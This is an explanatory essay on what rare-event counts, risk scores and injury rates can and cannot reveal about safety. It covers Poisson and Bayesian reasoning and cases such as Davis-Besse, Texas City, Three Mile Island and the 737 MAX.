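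## What can counts and event scores show when accidents are rare?

A reactor that has four scrams in a year, or one near-accident, may be badly run or just unlucky. A regulator can use basic probability theory to work out how strongly the events support one explanation over the other.

### How often does chance set off an alarm?

The Poisson distribution gives the chance of each possible number of events, provided that they happen independently and at a steady average rate. If λ is the average number in a period, then:

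chance of exactly N events = λ^N × e^(−λ) ÷ N!

Here e is about 2.718, and N! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to N (0! is 1).

Suppose a reactor's true rate is one scram a year, and the regulator flags any reactor with four or more in a year. The Poisson formula gives a 36.8% chance of no scrams, 36.8% of one, 18.4% of two and 6.1% of three, leaving a 1.9% chance of four or more. Among 95 such reactors, the regulator would get about 1.8 false alarms a year.

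If one reactor's rate then triples to three a year, the chance of four or more scrams is 35%, so the regulator would probably miss the change in the first year. Lowering the threshold to three scrams would raise the chance of noticing it to 58%, but would produce about 7.6 false alarms a year.

A fixed threshold is even less sensitive at a plant that has few scrams. A reactor that averages one scram every two years has a 0.2% chance of a false alarm, but if its rate triples, the chance of an alarm is only 6.6%. As US plants reduced their scrams after 1980, the same threshold became less likely to detect a plant that was getting worse.

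These figures assume that one scram doesn't make another more likely. If a faulty part can cause three scrams before anyone finds it, high counts and false alarms will both be more common than the formula predicts.

### Longer windows and larger groups

A longer window gives the regulator more events to analyze. The thresholds in this table keep the chance of a false alarm at about 2%.

| Window | Threshold | Chance of a false alarm at one scram a year | Chance of an alarm at three scrams a year |
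|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 scrams | 1.9% | 35% |
| 2 years | 6 scrams | 1.7% | 55% |
| 4 years | 9 scrams | 2.1% | 84% |

The last column assumes that the rate was three a year for the whole window. Soon after safety declines, though, a long window still consists mostly of years at the earlier, lower rate. One year after the rate triples, the four-year window has a 15% chance of setting off an alarm, less than half the one-year window's chance. After two years, the four-year window's chance is 41%.

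A regulator using one-year windows gets a new chance to detect a problem every year. Over four years at the tripled rate, the regulator would have an 82% chance of at least one alarm, almost as high as with the four-year window. But a sound reactor would have a 7.4% chance of at least one false alarm over the same period, compared with 2.1% with the four-year window. The main benefit of the longer window is therefore fewer false alarms, but the regulator responds more slowly.

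Counting many plants together also reduces the effect of chance, without the wait. The total can show that an industry is getting worse, but it can hide a problem at one plant. If 95 reactors average one scram a year each, their total will be between about 76 and 114 in 95% of years. If the rate rose by half at every reactor, the total would almost certainly exceed that range within a year. If the rate tripled at just one reactor, the expected total would rise only from 95 to 97, which is too small a change to distinguish from chance.

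### What does a clean record show?

The count is often zero. Statisticians then use the "rule of three": if no events occur in n units of exposure, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ n. The rule follows from the Poisson formula, which gives the chance of no events as e^(−rate × n). That chance is 5% when rate × n is about 3, so any higher rate would have produced at least one event more than 95% of the time.

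For a reactor that has run for 20 years without core damage, the limit is 3 ÷ 20, or 0.15 a year. The record rules out only rates higher than about one accident every seven years. To show from experience alone that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 a year, a regulator would need 30,000 reactor-years without core damage, which would take a fleet of 95 reactors about 316 years. One accident in that time would raise the 3 in the formula to about 4.7.

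The rule gives an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. It also assumes that the rate stayed the same, so 20 good years under one owner are weak evidence of a plant's safety after it has changed hands and cut its maintenance staff.

### Are injury rates mostly chance?

Many companies compare rates without allowing for chance. Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2021), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, studied the total recordable incident rate (TRIR), the number of recordable injuries and illnesses per 200,000 hours worked. A case is recordable if, for example, it needs more than first aid or keeps someone off work. US companies had used TRIR as their main safety measure for nearly 50 years. Companies use it to choose contractors and judge managers, and often report it to two decimal places.

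Ten construction companies provided monthly counts of injuries, deaths and hours worked over 15 years. The published total of 3.26 trillion hours is probably a misprint, because it would require about 109 million full-time workers. If the correct figure is 3.26 billion, the companies had about 109,000 full-time workers, which is plausible.

The researchers first used the Poisson distribution to calculate a 95% confidence interval, which is a range likely to contain the true rate. They compared two invented companies:

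| | Smaller company | Larger company |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries in the year | 7 | 24 |
| Hours worked | 980,000 | 6 million |
| TRIR | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.69 to 2.95 | 0.54 to 1.19 |

The smaller company looks almost twice as dangerous, but the researchers conclude that the two records are statistically indistinguishable. Overlapping intervals are only a rough test, but a direct comparison supports the conclusion. If the companies were equally safe, the smaller one would have at least 7 of the 31 injuries about 13% of the time.

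A company would need about 300 million hours of work, or a year's work by 150,000 full-time employees, to report a rate of 1.0 accurately to one decimal place. Counts of leaks and explosions are similarly imprecise. The invented refinery with two Tier 1 events in 1.6 million hours had a rate of 0.25, but the researchers' formula gives a 95% interval of 0.07 to 0.91.

Next, the researchers tested whether past rates predict future ones. They fitted a model to each company's history, tested it repeatedly on held-out data, and used simulations to estimate the role of chance. They report that TRIR is 96% to 98% random and had reasonable predictive power only with at least 100 months of data.

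The 96% to 98% figure is hard to interpret. Hallowell and colleagues explain that their best model predicted the observed rate in only 2% to 4% of trials, which doesn't show that chance causes 96% to 98% of the variation. Chance also has a smaller proportional effect on larger counts. It can easily double a monthly count of two injuries, but it typically moves a yearly count of 500 by only about 4%. Companies can still prevent injuries despite this randomness, though a company that halved its true rate could still see its monthly figures vary unpredictably.

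The researchers also found no association between changes in TRIR and deaths. Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so a real link would be hard to detect. Still, the finding gives managers no reason to treat a falling injury rate as evidence that they are preventing deaths, and BP's experience at Texas City supports the same conclusion.

Members of an industry research alliance funded the study. The researchers had used TRIR as a safety measure in several earlier papers, so the findings also cast doubt on that work. They recommend finding measurements that companies can make more often. *Measuring & Monitoring Safety Performance With High-Energy Control Assessments* (Oguz Erkal and Hallowell, 2023) proposes checking directly whether controls against serious hazards are in place. Such checks can produce many observations in a month when nobody is hurt.

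### What can one serious event show?

A regulator can learn more from a single event if that event is much less likely at a sound plant than at a degraded one. The regulator can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much the event changes the probability that the plant is degraded.

Suppose a regulator thinks, before looking at the year's events, that a plant has a 10% chance of being degraded. A degraded plant averages 0.02 severe precursors a year, and a sound plant averages 0.002. These rates are invented, and a precursor could count as "severe" if it carried at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage.

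Of 10,000 such plants, 1,000 would be degraded and 9,000 sound. In a year, about 19.6 of the degraded plants and 18.0 of the sound ones would have exactly one severe precursor. The chance that a plant with exactly one is degraded is therefore 19.6 ÷ 37.6, or about 52%. A year without a severe precursor lowers the chance only from 10% to 9.8%, because nearly all plants, including degraded ones, have none in a given year. It would take 42 such years in a row to bring the chance below 5%.

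The 52% depends heavily on the assumptions, as the table shows. Each row changes only the assumption listed.

| Assumption | Chance the plant is degraded after one severe precursor | After a quiet year |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 52% | 9.8% |
| Sound plants have 0.01 severe precursors a year | 18% | 9.9% |
| Sound plants have 0.0002 a year | 92% | 9.8% |
| Both rates are ten times higher | 48% | 8.5% |
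| Only 1% of plants are degraded | 9% | 0.98% |
| 30% of plants are degraded | 81% | 29.6% |

The ratio between the two rates and the prevalence of degraded plants matter most, while the absolute rates matter much less. In every row, a quiet year provides almost no reassurance.

The real ratio may be well below ten. In the review that Gavrilas cited, plants whose inspection findings shared a cross-cutting theme were nearly twice as likely as others to have a precursor of any severity. With a ratio of two, the chance that a plant is badly run after one severe precursor is only 18%. That is enough to justify an inspection, but not to conclude that the plant is badly run.

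An investigation can reduce the uncertainty about whether a plant is degraded. Suppose inspectors visit the plant after its severe precursor and look for long-neglected repairs, which they would find at 80% of degraded plants and 20% of sound ones. Finding neglect would raise the chance that the plant is degraded from 52% to 81%, and finding none would lower it to 21%. A storm can cut off outside power at any plant, however well run, so the condition of the plant's equipment during the storm is better evidence about the owner than the storm itself.

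Scrams are much more common, so a year without one is more informative. Suppose a degraded plant averages three scrams a year and a sound plant averages one, again with a 10% chance that the plant is degraded. Four scrams in a year raise that chance to 55%, about as much as one severe precursor did. A year without scrams lowers it to 1.5%. But a plant can avoid scrams and still have neglected its emergency generators, so a year without scrams is evidence only against the kinds of decline that cause them.

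### What does the precursor index add?

The NRC tries to identify an industry trend from these rare events with its precursor index, which is the sum of event scores divided by reactor-years. According to Hunter, the index counts a long-running fault over its entire duration, whereas the fault's individual score usually covers no more than one year.

Two of the 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024 accounted for about 65% of the total risk, so each carried, on average, as much risk as about 67 of the others combined. Both began with a loss of outside power and had at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to core damage, the level at which the NRC calls a precursor "important".

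Because such events are rare, chance can swing the index widely. If the long-run average is two per decade, there is about a 14% chance of none in the next decade and about the same chance of four or more. If the events were of similar size and nothing else changed, the decade's total would fall by 65% with no events and rise by at least 65% with four or more, even though the plants had become neither safer nor more dangerous.

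An engineer would learn more about what to fix from the reports on the two events, because they cover what failed, in what order, and what protection remained, all of which the index omits. The sum does show that the other 72 precursors together carried about half as much risk as the two important ones, so studying only the worst cases would be a mistake. A simple count of important precursors works as well as the index for judging whether they are becoming more common, and it is easier to understand.

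Some of the scores in the sum are rough. The seven white findings among the 2024 precursors, for example, could total anywhere from 7 to 70 in a million. Even the top of that range is below the minimum for one important precursor, so better estimates for the small events would not change the index much, although an error in the score of one of the largest events could.

### How much do ten-year trends show?

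Each year the NRC tests whether precursors have become more or less common over the previous ten years. The test gives a p-value, the chance of seeing at least as strong a trend if the true rate had not changed. The NRC counts a trend as statistically significant if the p-value is 0.05 or less.

Three years made a large difference to the results. The table compares the NRC's report for 2021 with Hunter's for 2024.

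| Precursors | Ten years to 2021 | Ten years to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of core damage at least 1 in 100,000 | Falling (p = 0.01) | No trend (0.3) |
| Events that began with a disturbance | Falling (0.002) | No trend (0.1) |
| Degraded conditions | Falling (0.001) | No trend (0.8) |
| Losses of outside power | Falling (0.01) | No trend (0.4) |
| Diesel generator failures | No trend (0.9) | No trend (0.2) |
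| At boiling-water reactors | Falling (0.02) | Falling (0.05) |
| At pressurized-water reactors | Falling (0.0002) | No trend (0.2) |

Hunter also found no trend for all precursors together (p = 0.6). The earlier falling trends disappeared as years with more precursors dropped out of the ten-year window, so their loss doesn't mean that plants got worse. In its report for 2020, the NRC counted 114 precursors over ten years. The count for the ten years to 2024 was 74, the lowest for any ten-year period since the programme began. Both periods include 2015–2020, so the difference implies about 40 more precursors in 2011–2014 than in 2021–2024.

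Counts from single years can also mislead. The NRC described the two precursors of 2019 as a historic low, and there were ten in 2024. This increase could be due to chance. If the true average was 7.4 a year throughout, about one decade in five would include a year with two or fewer precursors, and about one year in five would have ten or more.

The NRC has taken both falling and flat trends as signs that its oversight was still effective. An earlier report cited falling trends, and Hunter cites the absence of any significant increase in 2015–2024. The second inference is weaker because the test could easily miss a real increase. With 74 precursors, a simple comparison of the decade's two halves would detect a 50% rise only about 40% of the time. There were only two important precursors, too few for any test to reliably detect a rise. Even if both had happened in the second half of the decade,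 chance alone would produce that pattern one time in four.

Testing many groups raises the risk of finding a trend where none exists. The NRC's *ASP Trend Analysis Guidance* describes nine overlapping categories. If they were independent and none had a real trend, the chance of at least one significant result would be 37%. The borderline fall at boiling-water reactors is therefore weak evidence of improvement. Hunter's figures stop at 2024, and the NRC released its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* in June 2026.

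### The rise in diesel generator failures

In 2022–2024, failures of emergency diesel generators led to 16 precursors, tying 1990–1992 for the most in any three-year period of the programme. The ten-year trend test for this group still showed no significant change.

The recent total looks more unusual when compared with earlier years. According to the NRC's report for 2020, generator failures caused 29% of the decade's 70 degraded-condition precursors, or about two a year. At that rate, the chance of 16 or more such precursors in three years is about 1 in 2,000.

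This overstates the evidence, partly because one failure can count as a precursor at two reactors, as happened at Sequoyah in 2023 and Susquehanna in 2024. There were therefore at most 14 separate failures, and at the old rate the chance of 14 or more is about 1 in 280. The staff also noticed the increase after looking at many groups, and such a search will always turn up some unusual runs. Even so, the increase is probably large enough to be worth explaining.

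The events of 2024 had no single faulty part in common. At Catawba, a controller for a generator room's ventilation failed. At Susquehanna, the system that supplies a generator's magnetic field had a fault, and at FitzPatrick in New York State, a failed gasket caused an oil leak. Engineers would have to compare reports on many such events to see whether ageing, poor maintenance or better detection explains the rise.

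The index could fall while generators became less reliable. An earlier NRC report found that generator precursors increased while the total risk from precursors decreased. Generators matter most when a plant loses outside power, which is how both of the decade's most serious precursors began.

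## Which accidents did each measure fail to foresee?

Safety measures also fail for reasons other than chance. Before several serious events, the totals looked good because they covered a different hazard, or because the danger was growing without causing anything the regulator counted. In other cases, engineers had already studied a similar event, but the lesson did not reach the people who needed it, or the response was too weak.

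### Davis-Besse: a green plant with a hole in its reactor

In March 2002, workers repairing a cracked tube at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked from the crack and eaten through more than six inches of carbon steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick held back the reactor's high-pressure water there, and it had begun to bulge and crack. If it had burst and the backup systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted. The NRC preliminarily estimated that the plant could have run for another 2 to 13 months before the lid gave way.

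The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, had received only green ratings since the Reactor Oversight Process began in April 2000, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by GAO, the investigative arm of Congress. One indicator measured leakage of cooling water, but the leak that caused the damage was far too small to change that indicator's colour.

| Unidentified leakage at Davis-Besse | Gallons per minute |
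|---|---|
| Limit in the plant's licence | 1 |
| Threshold between green and white | 0.5 |
| Before mid-1998 | about 0.06 or less |
| Peak in 1998–99 | 0.8 |
| After repairs in 1999 | 0.15 to 0.25 |
| Leak that caused the cavity, by FirstEnergy's later estimate | 0.025 |

Staff could not measure leakage precisely. They compared the amount of water that should have been in the system with the amount they could account for, and on some days the result was negative. That variation would have hidden a leak of 0.025 gallons per minute.

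The NRC's leakage indicator did not exist in 1999, when leakage at Davis-Besse peaked. NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* notes that the indicator would have been white that year and led to an extra inspection. The inspection might not have helped, because most of the leakage then came from a relief valve, and inspectors could have accepted the valve as the whole explanation. After FirstEnergy repaired the valve, leakage stayed at more than twice its old level. The NRC's fixed threshold did not catch this change, but an alert level based on the plant's own record, like those airlines use, probably would have.

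The corrosion also had symptoms that someone could have counted, but nobody had made an indicator out of them. FirstEnergy had seldom needed to clean the air coolers in the reactor building before 1998, but it cleaned boric acid off them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. Staff used to change the filters on the radiation monitors monthly, but at times they had to change them daily. In 1999 the filters began to collect rust, which a laboratory thought had probably come from a very small steam leak.

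Individual warnings had less effect than they should have. After boric acid corroded three of the eight nuts on a valve at the plant, the NRC carried out a special inspection and issued a violation in August 1999. It never checked whether FirstEnergy had made the improvements it promised to its corrosion programme. In the spring of 2000, an NRC inspector based at the plant learned of boric acid on the reactor lid. He thought it insignificant, assumed that FirstEnergy would clean it up, and didn't tell his supervisor.

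The good ratings also reduced the chance that inspectors would find the problem. The NRC's regional office regarded FirstEnergy as a good performer, so managers spent little time on the plant in their assessment meetings and sent their limited staff to plants with known problems. Five consecutive inspection reports discussed the leakage in 1999. From 2000, the new process limited reports to issues of more than minor significance, and GAO found that they no longer mentioned the leakage.

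Cracks found at another plant eventually led to the discovery. In 2001, inspections at Oconee in South Carolina found cracks running around several of the tubes in a reactor lid, which could have let a tube break free. The NRC asked similar plants to inspect their own tubes by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its refuelling shutdown at the end of March 2002. The NRC drafted an order to close FirstEnergy's plant, then accepted a compromise date in mid-February. GAO's consultants found that the risk estimate the NRC had made to help it decide was too low, and that the NRC had not analysed the estimate's uncertainty. Even so, the estimate exceeded the risk that the NRC generally accepted.

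The NRC's task force concluded that the damage was preventable. It found that the agency, the plant and the industry had all failed to follow up on experience with leaks and cracks elsewhere, and that the NRC had not combined what its own staff knew. GAO recommended better ways to detect a decline early. The NRC disagreed with that recommendation, and NRC (2004) complained that GAO's draft did not give a balanced view of the NRC's actions.

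After the discovery, the NRC rated the problem red, Nuclear Engineering International reported. The plant had gone from green to the worst colour without passing through white or yellow. The NRC's precursor analysts later put the added chance of core damage at about 6 in 1,000. Their event assessment showed the danger clearly, but they made it only after workers had found the hole.

### Texas City and Deepwater Horizon: counting injuries

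Managers at BP's Texas City refinery were watching its recordable injury rate, which was very low before the explosion of March 2005 but had little to do with explosions. The rate was a poor measure even of harm to workers, because BP's version counted a death the same as any other recordable injury. There had been 23 deaths at the refinery in the 30 years before the explosion.

On the day of the explosion, operators were restarting a processing unit after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into a tower for over three hours without letting any out, while a faulty gauge showed the level falling. The liquid overflowed into a drum of 1950s design, which had an open stack and no flare to burn off escaping material. It shot out of the top of the stack, and the vapour ignited. The explosion killed 15 people, all of them in or near office trailers close to the drum.

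Smaller versions of this accident had already happened. The CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) describes eight earlier serious releases of flammable material from the same stack, and liquid rising too high in the tower during most of the unit's startups. Neither BP nor Amoco, the previous owner, investigated these events. A rule requiring an investigation of every serious release would have given them eight chances to learn that the stack was dangerous.

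BP also had totals for the right hazard, such as losses of containment, which rose by half between 2002 and 2004. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), led by James Baker, found that the company tracked some relevant figures but apparently did not understand or accept what they implied about the risk of a major accident. BP instead took improving injury rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable.

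Part of the problem was how BP combined its data. Refineries reported to a division, which reported to the company's leaders. The figures that formally reached the division's top level no longer showed each refinery separately, so the total could hide a bad year at one site. The panel also believed that BP's system probably led staff to report too few incidents and near misses.

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulated the refinery, relied on injury rates too, concentrating its inspections on workplaces where many people were hurt. It visited Texas City several times, mainly after deaths, but made only one planned inspection of process safety there, in 1998, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*. After the explosion, OSHA found 301 violations that it classed as egregious and wilful.

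The CSB blamed failings at every level of BP, including cost-cutting and too little attention to major hazards. The Baker panel found serious weaknesses in process safety at all five of BP's US refineries, so injury rates had been misleading at more than one site.

Five years later, another BP project had a disaster after a good injury record. On 20 April 2010, gas and oil burst from a well that the drilling rig *Deepwater Horizon* was finishing in the Gulf of Mexico. Explosions killed 11 people, and one of the largest oil spills in history began. The rig had gone seven years without an injury that kept someone off work. Managers from BP and from Transocean, the rig's owner, were aboard that day, partly to congratulate the crew on its record.

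That record provided little information about the chance of a blowout. A better warning came on 8 March, when oil and gas entered the same well and the crew took about half an hour to notice. Another had come in December 2009 on a Transocean rig in the North Sea. The crew had tested a barrier in the well and believed it was sound, so they paid less attention while replacing heavy drilling fluid with seawater. The barrier failed, and they only just shut the well in time. Transocean prepared a presentation about the event and sent an advisory to some of its North Sea rigs.

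The presidential commission that investigated the spill found that neither document had reached the crew of *Deepwater Horizon*, who were also replacing heavy fluid with seawater when their well blew out. They had misread a pressure test and believed that the cement at the bottom of the well was holding. The commission traced most of the mistakes to management failures at BP and its contractors. The total had therefore covered a different hazard, and the assessment of a very similar event elsewhere had not been passed on to the crew.

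### Three Mile Island: a known fault and an uninformed crew

Davis-Besse had also had an earlier warning. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open on the pressurizer, the tank that keeps a reactor's cooling water under pressure. As steam escaped, the pressure fell and water began to boil elsewhere in the system. The steam bubbles pushed water up into the pressurizer, so its gauge showed plenty of water while the reactor was losing it. The operators relied on the gauge and cut back the emergency pumps.

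The reactor was at only 9% power, and the crew closed off the stuck valve after about 20 minutes, so there was no serious damage. The NRC and the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, both investigated, but according to the President's Commission that later investigated Three Mile Island, neither told the owners of similar plants what operators should do if the same thing happened again.

Some of the manufacturer's engineers saw the danger. In the blog post *A Little Background*, Devanney recounts that Joe Kelly suggested in November 1977 that the company warn its customers. A colleague in the department that wrote operating procedures replied sarcastically that the operators had done the right thing, since everything had come out all right. Bert Dunn, who was responsible for emergency cooling, sent a stronger memo in February 1978. The President's Commission found that a senior engineer's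 warning 13 months before the accident could have prevented it but "fell between the cracks."

On 28 March 1979, the same type of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania while the reactor was close to full power. The operators did not close off the leak for more than two hours. They also cut back the emergency pumps because they saw a high water level in the pressurizer, and about half of the core melted.

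The NRC's letter grades had given no warning, since the plant had Bs, and the industry did not yet have its later sets of indicators. These valves had stuck open nine times before at plants with Babcock & Wilcox reactors, and the President's Commission found that the manufacturer had not told its customers about the failures or stressed them in its training. A simple count of the failures would have shown operators that the valve was unreliable, but they would still have needed the 1977 investigation to learn why the pressurizer gauge would mislead them.

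An event like the one in 1977 can look harmless to people who judge it by its outcome, as the colleague who dismissed Kelly's memo did. Conditional core damage probability is meant to prevent this mistake. But the NRC set up its precursor programme only after Three Mile Island, and its analysts then ranked the 1977 event among the most serious of the decade.

### The 737 MAX: a risk estimate that did not ground the aircraft

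Aviation's accident totals were very low before the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. In 2017, the year the aircraft entered service, no passenger jet anywhere in the world had a fatal crash on a commercial flight. Older aircraft made up nearly all of the fleet, so this record was weak evidence about a new design.

On 29 October 2018, a 737 MAX operated by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard. A faulty sensor had caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, when the crew kept control with help from an extra pilot in the cockpit. Indonesian investigators said that the earlier flight was a serious incident under Annex 13, which would have required an investigation. But the crew's written report left out important details, and the airline put the aircraft back into service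 the next morning.

Within days of the crash, on 7 November, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to tell pilots how to recognise and counter the fault, while Boeing worked on new software. In early December, FAA staff estimated that the design would cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing never changed it. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar failure, killing 157 people. Other countries grounded the aircraft, and the FAA followed on 13 March.

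A committee of the US House of Representatives made the estimate public that December. The 15 crashes were spread over the life of the fleet, so the estimate implied a low risk in the short term. The analysis assumed a future fleet of about 4,800 aircraft. If each flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would amount to one for every 9,600 years of flying by a single aircraft. An average of roughly 300 were in service between the two crashes, so the chance of another crash in those four months would have been only about 1%. FAA officials who expected new software within months could have regarded this risk as tolerable.

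That figure depended on an assumption that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly to the fault. If the true number had been 90, the chance of a crash in those four months would have been about 11%. The Lion Air crew had faced several alarms at once without knowing that MCAS existed. The Ethiopian crew knew about the FAA's order and began to follow the procedure, but could not regain control. The House committee concluded that the FAA had failed in its oversight of Boeing and that the assumptions about pilots had been wrong.

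The NRC's decision about Davis-Besse in 2001 was similar to the FAA's. In both cases, a single event revealed a hazard, and the regulator estimated, with much uncertainty, that the long-term risk was worrying. It then allowed operation to continue for a limited time with some precautions. At Davis-Besse, FirstEnergy lowered the reactor's temperature slightly and assigned an operator to start emergency cooling if needed. The lining in the reactor lid held until the plant shut down. If it had burst in January 2002, the NRC's decision would probably be as notorious as the FAA's.

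### How often are good indicators right?

All these cases are well known because an accident or near-disaster followed, so they can show how a measure fails but not how often it fails. Nobody writes an official report on a plant that had green indicators and then ran safely for 20 years, or on an event assessment that led to a repair and prevented an accident.

Even with a good indicator, many accidents would happen at well-rated plants, because most plants are rated as good. Suppose that each of the five US reactors outside the top category at the end of 2025 was ten times as likely as each of the other 90 to have a serious event. About 64% of serious events would still happen at the 90 top-rated reactors. If the ratings were worthless, the figure would be about 95%. A handful of famous accidents at well-rated plants cannot show whether the ratings are this informative or worthless.

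A fair test records the indicators of all the plants or companies, then compares what happens to those with good and bad results. Such tests are less common than accident reports, and their results are mixed. Hallowell and colleagues found no association between changes in construction companies' injury rates and deaths. In aviation, Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang compared US jet airlines in the early 1990s. Airlines with more non-fatal accidents and incidents had, if anything, a slightly lower risk of passenger deaths. There were too few fatal crashes to establish that the relationship was real, but the study provided no evidence that passengers would be safer on airlines with fewer incidents. Airlines may also differ in how readily they report incidents.

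The most encouraging result comes from the NRC review that Gavrilas cited, which found that plants with a cross-cutting theme were nearly twice as likely to have a precursor. This supports paying attention to patterns in minor findings, which the NRC failed to do at Davis-Besse. But the review measured precursors rather than accidents, and with only a twofold difference, most precursors would still occur at plants without a theme unless themes were very common.

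Precursors are also frequent enough to test the Action Matrix. If about 5% of plants were outside the top category at any time and the ratings had no predictive value, those plants would have had about four of the 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024. If they were three times as likely as other plants to have a precursor, they would have had about 11. They would have eight or more about 4% of the time by chance alone, but more than 80% of the time if the threefold difference were real. The analyst would have to use each plant's rating from before the event, because the precursor itself may have led to a white finding.

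## How do reporting rules and incentives change what is measured?

A company can improve a safety figure by making its work safer or by recording fewer events. Recording fewer events is cheaper, and more tempting when bonuses, contracts or inspections depend on the figure. Event assessments have a similar weakness, because someone must decide how serious an event was and whether the company was at fault.

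### Injury rates and bonuses

Many workplace injuries are borderline cases for reporting. Under US rules, a cut is recordable if it needs stitches but not if it needs only a bandage, so a supervisor who sends the worker to the first-aid box keeps the recorded injury rate down. GAO surveyed occupational health practitioners for a 2009 report, and more than a third said they had been pressured to give too little treatment so that an injury would not have to be recorded.

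Tahira Probst and colleagues (2008) compared the injury logs of 38 construction companies with medical records. Companies whose workers described a good safety climate had left out 47% of the injuries they should have recorded, while those with a poor climate had left out 81%. At those rates, if two contractors of the same size each had 100 recordable injuries, the one with the good climate would record 53 and the other would record 19. A customer who chose by injury rate would therefore hire the contractor with the poor climate.

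The same pressure can affect how leaks are classified. Engineers usually have to estimate how much gas escaped, and an estimate of 480 kg instead of 520 kg moves an outdoor release from Tier 1 to Tier 2.

Bonuses can reward the wrong thing even when everyone reports honestly. The CSB found that cost made up half of the bonus formula at the Texas City refinery and safety a tenth. In 2004, the formula's only safety measure was the recordable injury rate. Nine Transocean employees died on *Deepwater Horizon* in 2010. The company then told shareholders that, by its incident rate and a measure of potential severity, the year had been its best ever for safety, and it paid its executives part of their safety bonus. After a public outcry, the executives donated the money to a fund for the victims' families.

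### Could counting scrams make a reactor less safe?

Owners can hardly hide a scram, because the power station suddenly stops supplying the grid. The worry was that using scrams as an indicator might change what operators do.

Suppose a plant has had three scrams in the past year and a feedwater pump starts to fail. The crew can shut the reactor down by hand, or reduce power and try to save the pump. A fourth scram would turn the indicator white and bring extra inspectors. But if they try to save the pump and it fails, the reactor will scram anyway, with less water in the system.

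If the count excluded manual scrams, a crew expecting an automatic scram could keep the shutdown out of it by scramming the reactor manually first. That is usually the safer choice, but the count would then miss the fault that made the shutdown necessary.

The NRC tried a replacement indicator that would probably have missed some scrams, but it continued to count both manual and automatic ones. That seems reasonable, since most plants have so few scrams that missing one matters. Counting manual scrams may give crews a reason to hesitate before starting one, but they gain less by hesitating because a separate indicator counts unplanned power changes of more than 20%.

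An investigator can find out whether a crew hesitated to shut down a reactor by checking, after an automatic scram (emergency shutdown), whether the crew had good reason to act earlier. This hesitation can't be identified from scram totals alone.

### Disputes, delays and hindsight

An owner has the most to gain from contesting an event's rating when the estimate is close to a boundary between ratings. The owner can argue that there was no performance deficiency, that the fault lasted a shorter time, or that operators could have restarted the equipment. The owner knows the plant better than the NRC does, so some of these arguments are right. They also take time to resolve. Workers found the hole in the Davis-Besse reactor lid in March 2002, and the NRC did not make its red rating final until May 2003.

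The NRC has recently tried to shorten such disputes. Morgan Lewis, a law firm that advises plant owners, reports in its briefing *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) that new procedures let staff offer the owner a choice between contesting a preliminary rating and going straight to the final one. A review board now considers cases where NRC staff disagree about whether a deficiency is worth recording.

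Knowing how an event ended also distorts judgments of it. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that people told an outcome overestimate how predictable it was, an effect known as hindsight bias. Robert Caplan and colleagues (1991) asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases where a patient had been harmed. Each case had two versions, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. The share who rated the care appropriate was about 30 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent.

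Safety investigators may judge a crew too harshly when its mistake led to a disaster and too leniently when the same mistake did no harm. Conditional core damage probability only partly corrects for this bias, because the analyst still has to estimate how likely the operators were to recover, and knowing that they did may change the estimate.

Publicity affects which events get attention. After a train carrying toxic chemicals derailed at East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023, American news outlets reported many derailments that they would previously have ignored, though the country was already having more than 1,000 a year. A regulator that investigates whatever is in the news will miss dangerous events that get no coverage, so written criteria for starting an investigation are useful even when they are imperfect.

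### Getting people to report

The simplest remedy for underreporting is to require reports and punish those who withhold them. US reactor owners can be fined for failing to report an event, and individuals who deliberately falsify records can be prosecuted. Penalties work best for events that leave other evidence, such as a scram or a hospital admission, and work badly for near misses known only to the person who made the mistake.

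Aviation developed a different method after an avoidable crash. In autumn 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood an approach to an airport near Washington and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots but not those of other airlines. Six weeks later, TWA Flight 514 hit the same mountain, killing all 92 people aboard.

The FAA set up a reporting programme the following year, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, began collecting the reports instead. In this scheme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing what it learns. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it waives the penalty if all of these conditions hold:

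- the pilot reported to NASA within ten days
- the violation was unintentional
- it involved no crime or accident
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years

The system has received more than two million reports. They are valuable for finding hazards, but they can't show how often events occur, because nobody knows what share of events people report.

Denmark provides clearer evidence that protection increases reporting. In 2001 it passed a law that gave air traffic controllers confidentiality and immunity for most mistakes they reported, and made it an offence not to report. Danish air traffic control received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. A regulator that used the number of reports as a safety indicator would have wrongly concluded that flying had become far more dangerous. The figures also do not show how many accidents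 the extra reports prevented.

The same reasoning supports separating learning from punishment, so Annex 13 investigations and the NRC's special teams do not assign blame. A drawback is that the public may reasonably want someone held to account. Protection from punishment usually does not cover deliberate violations.

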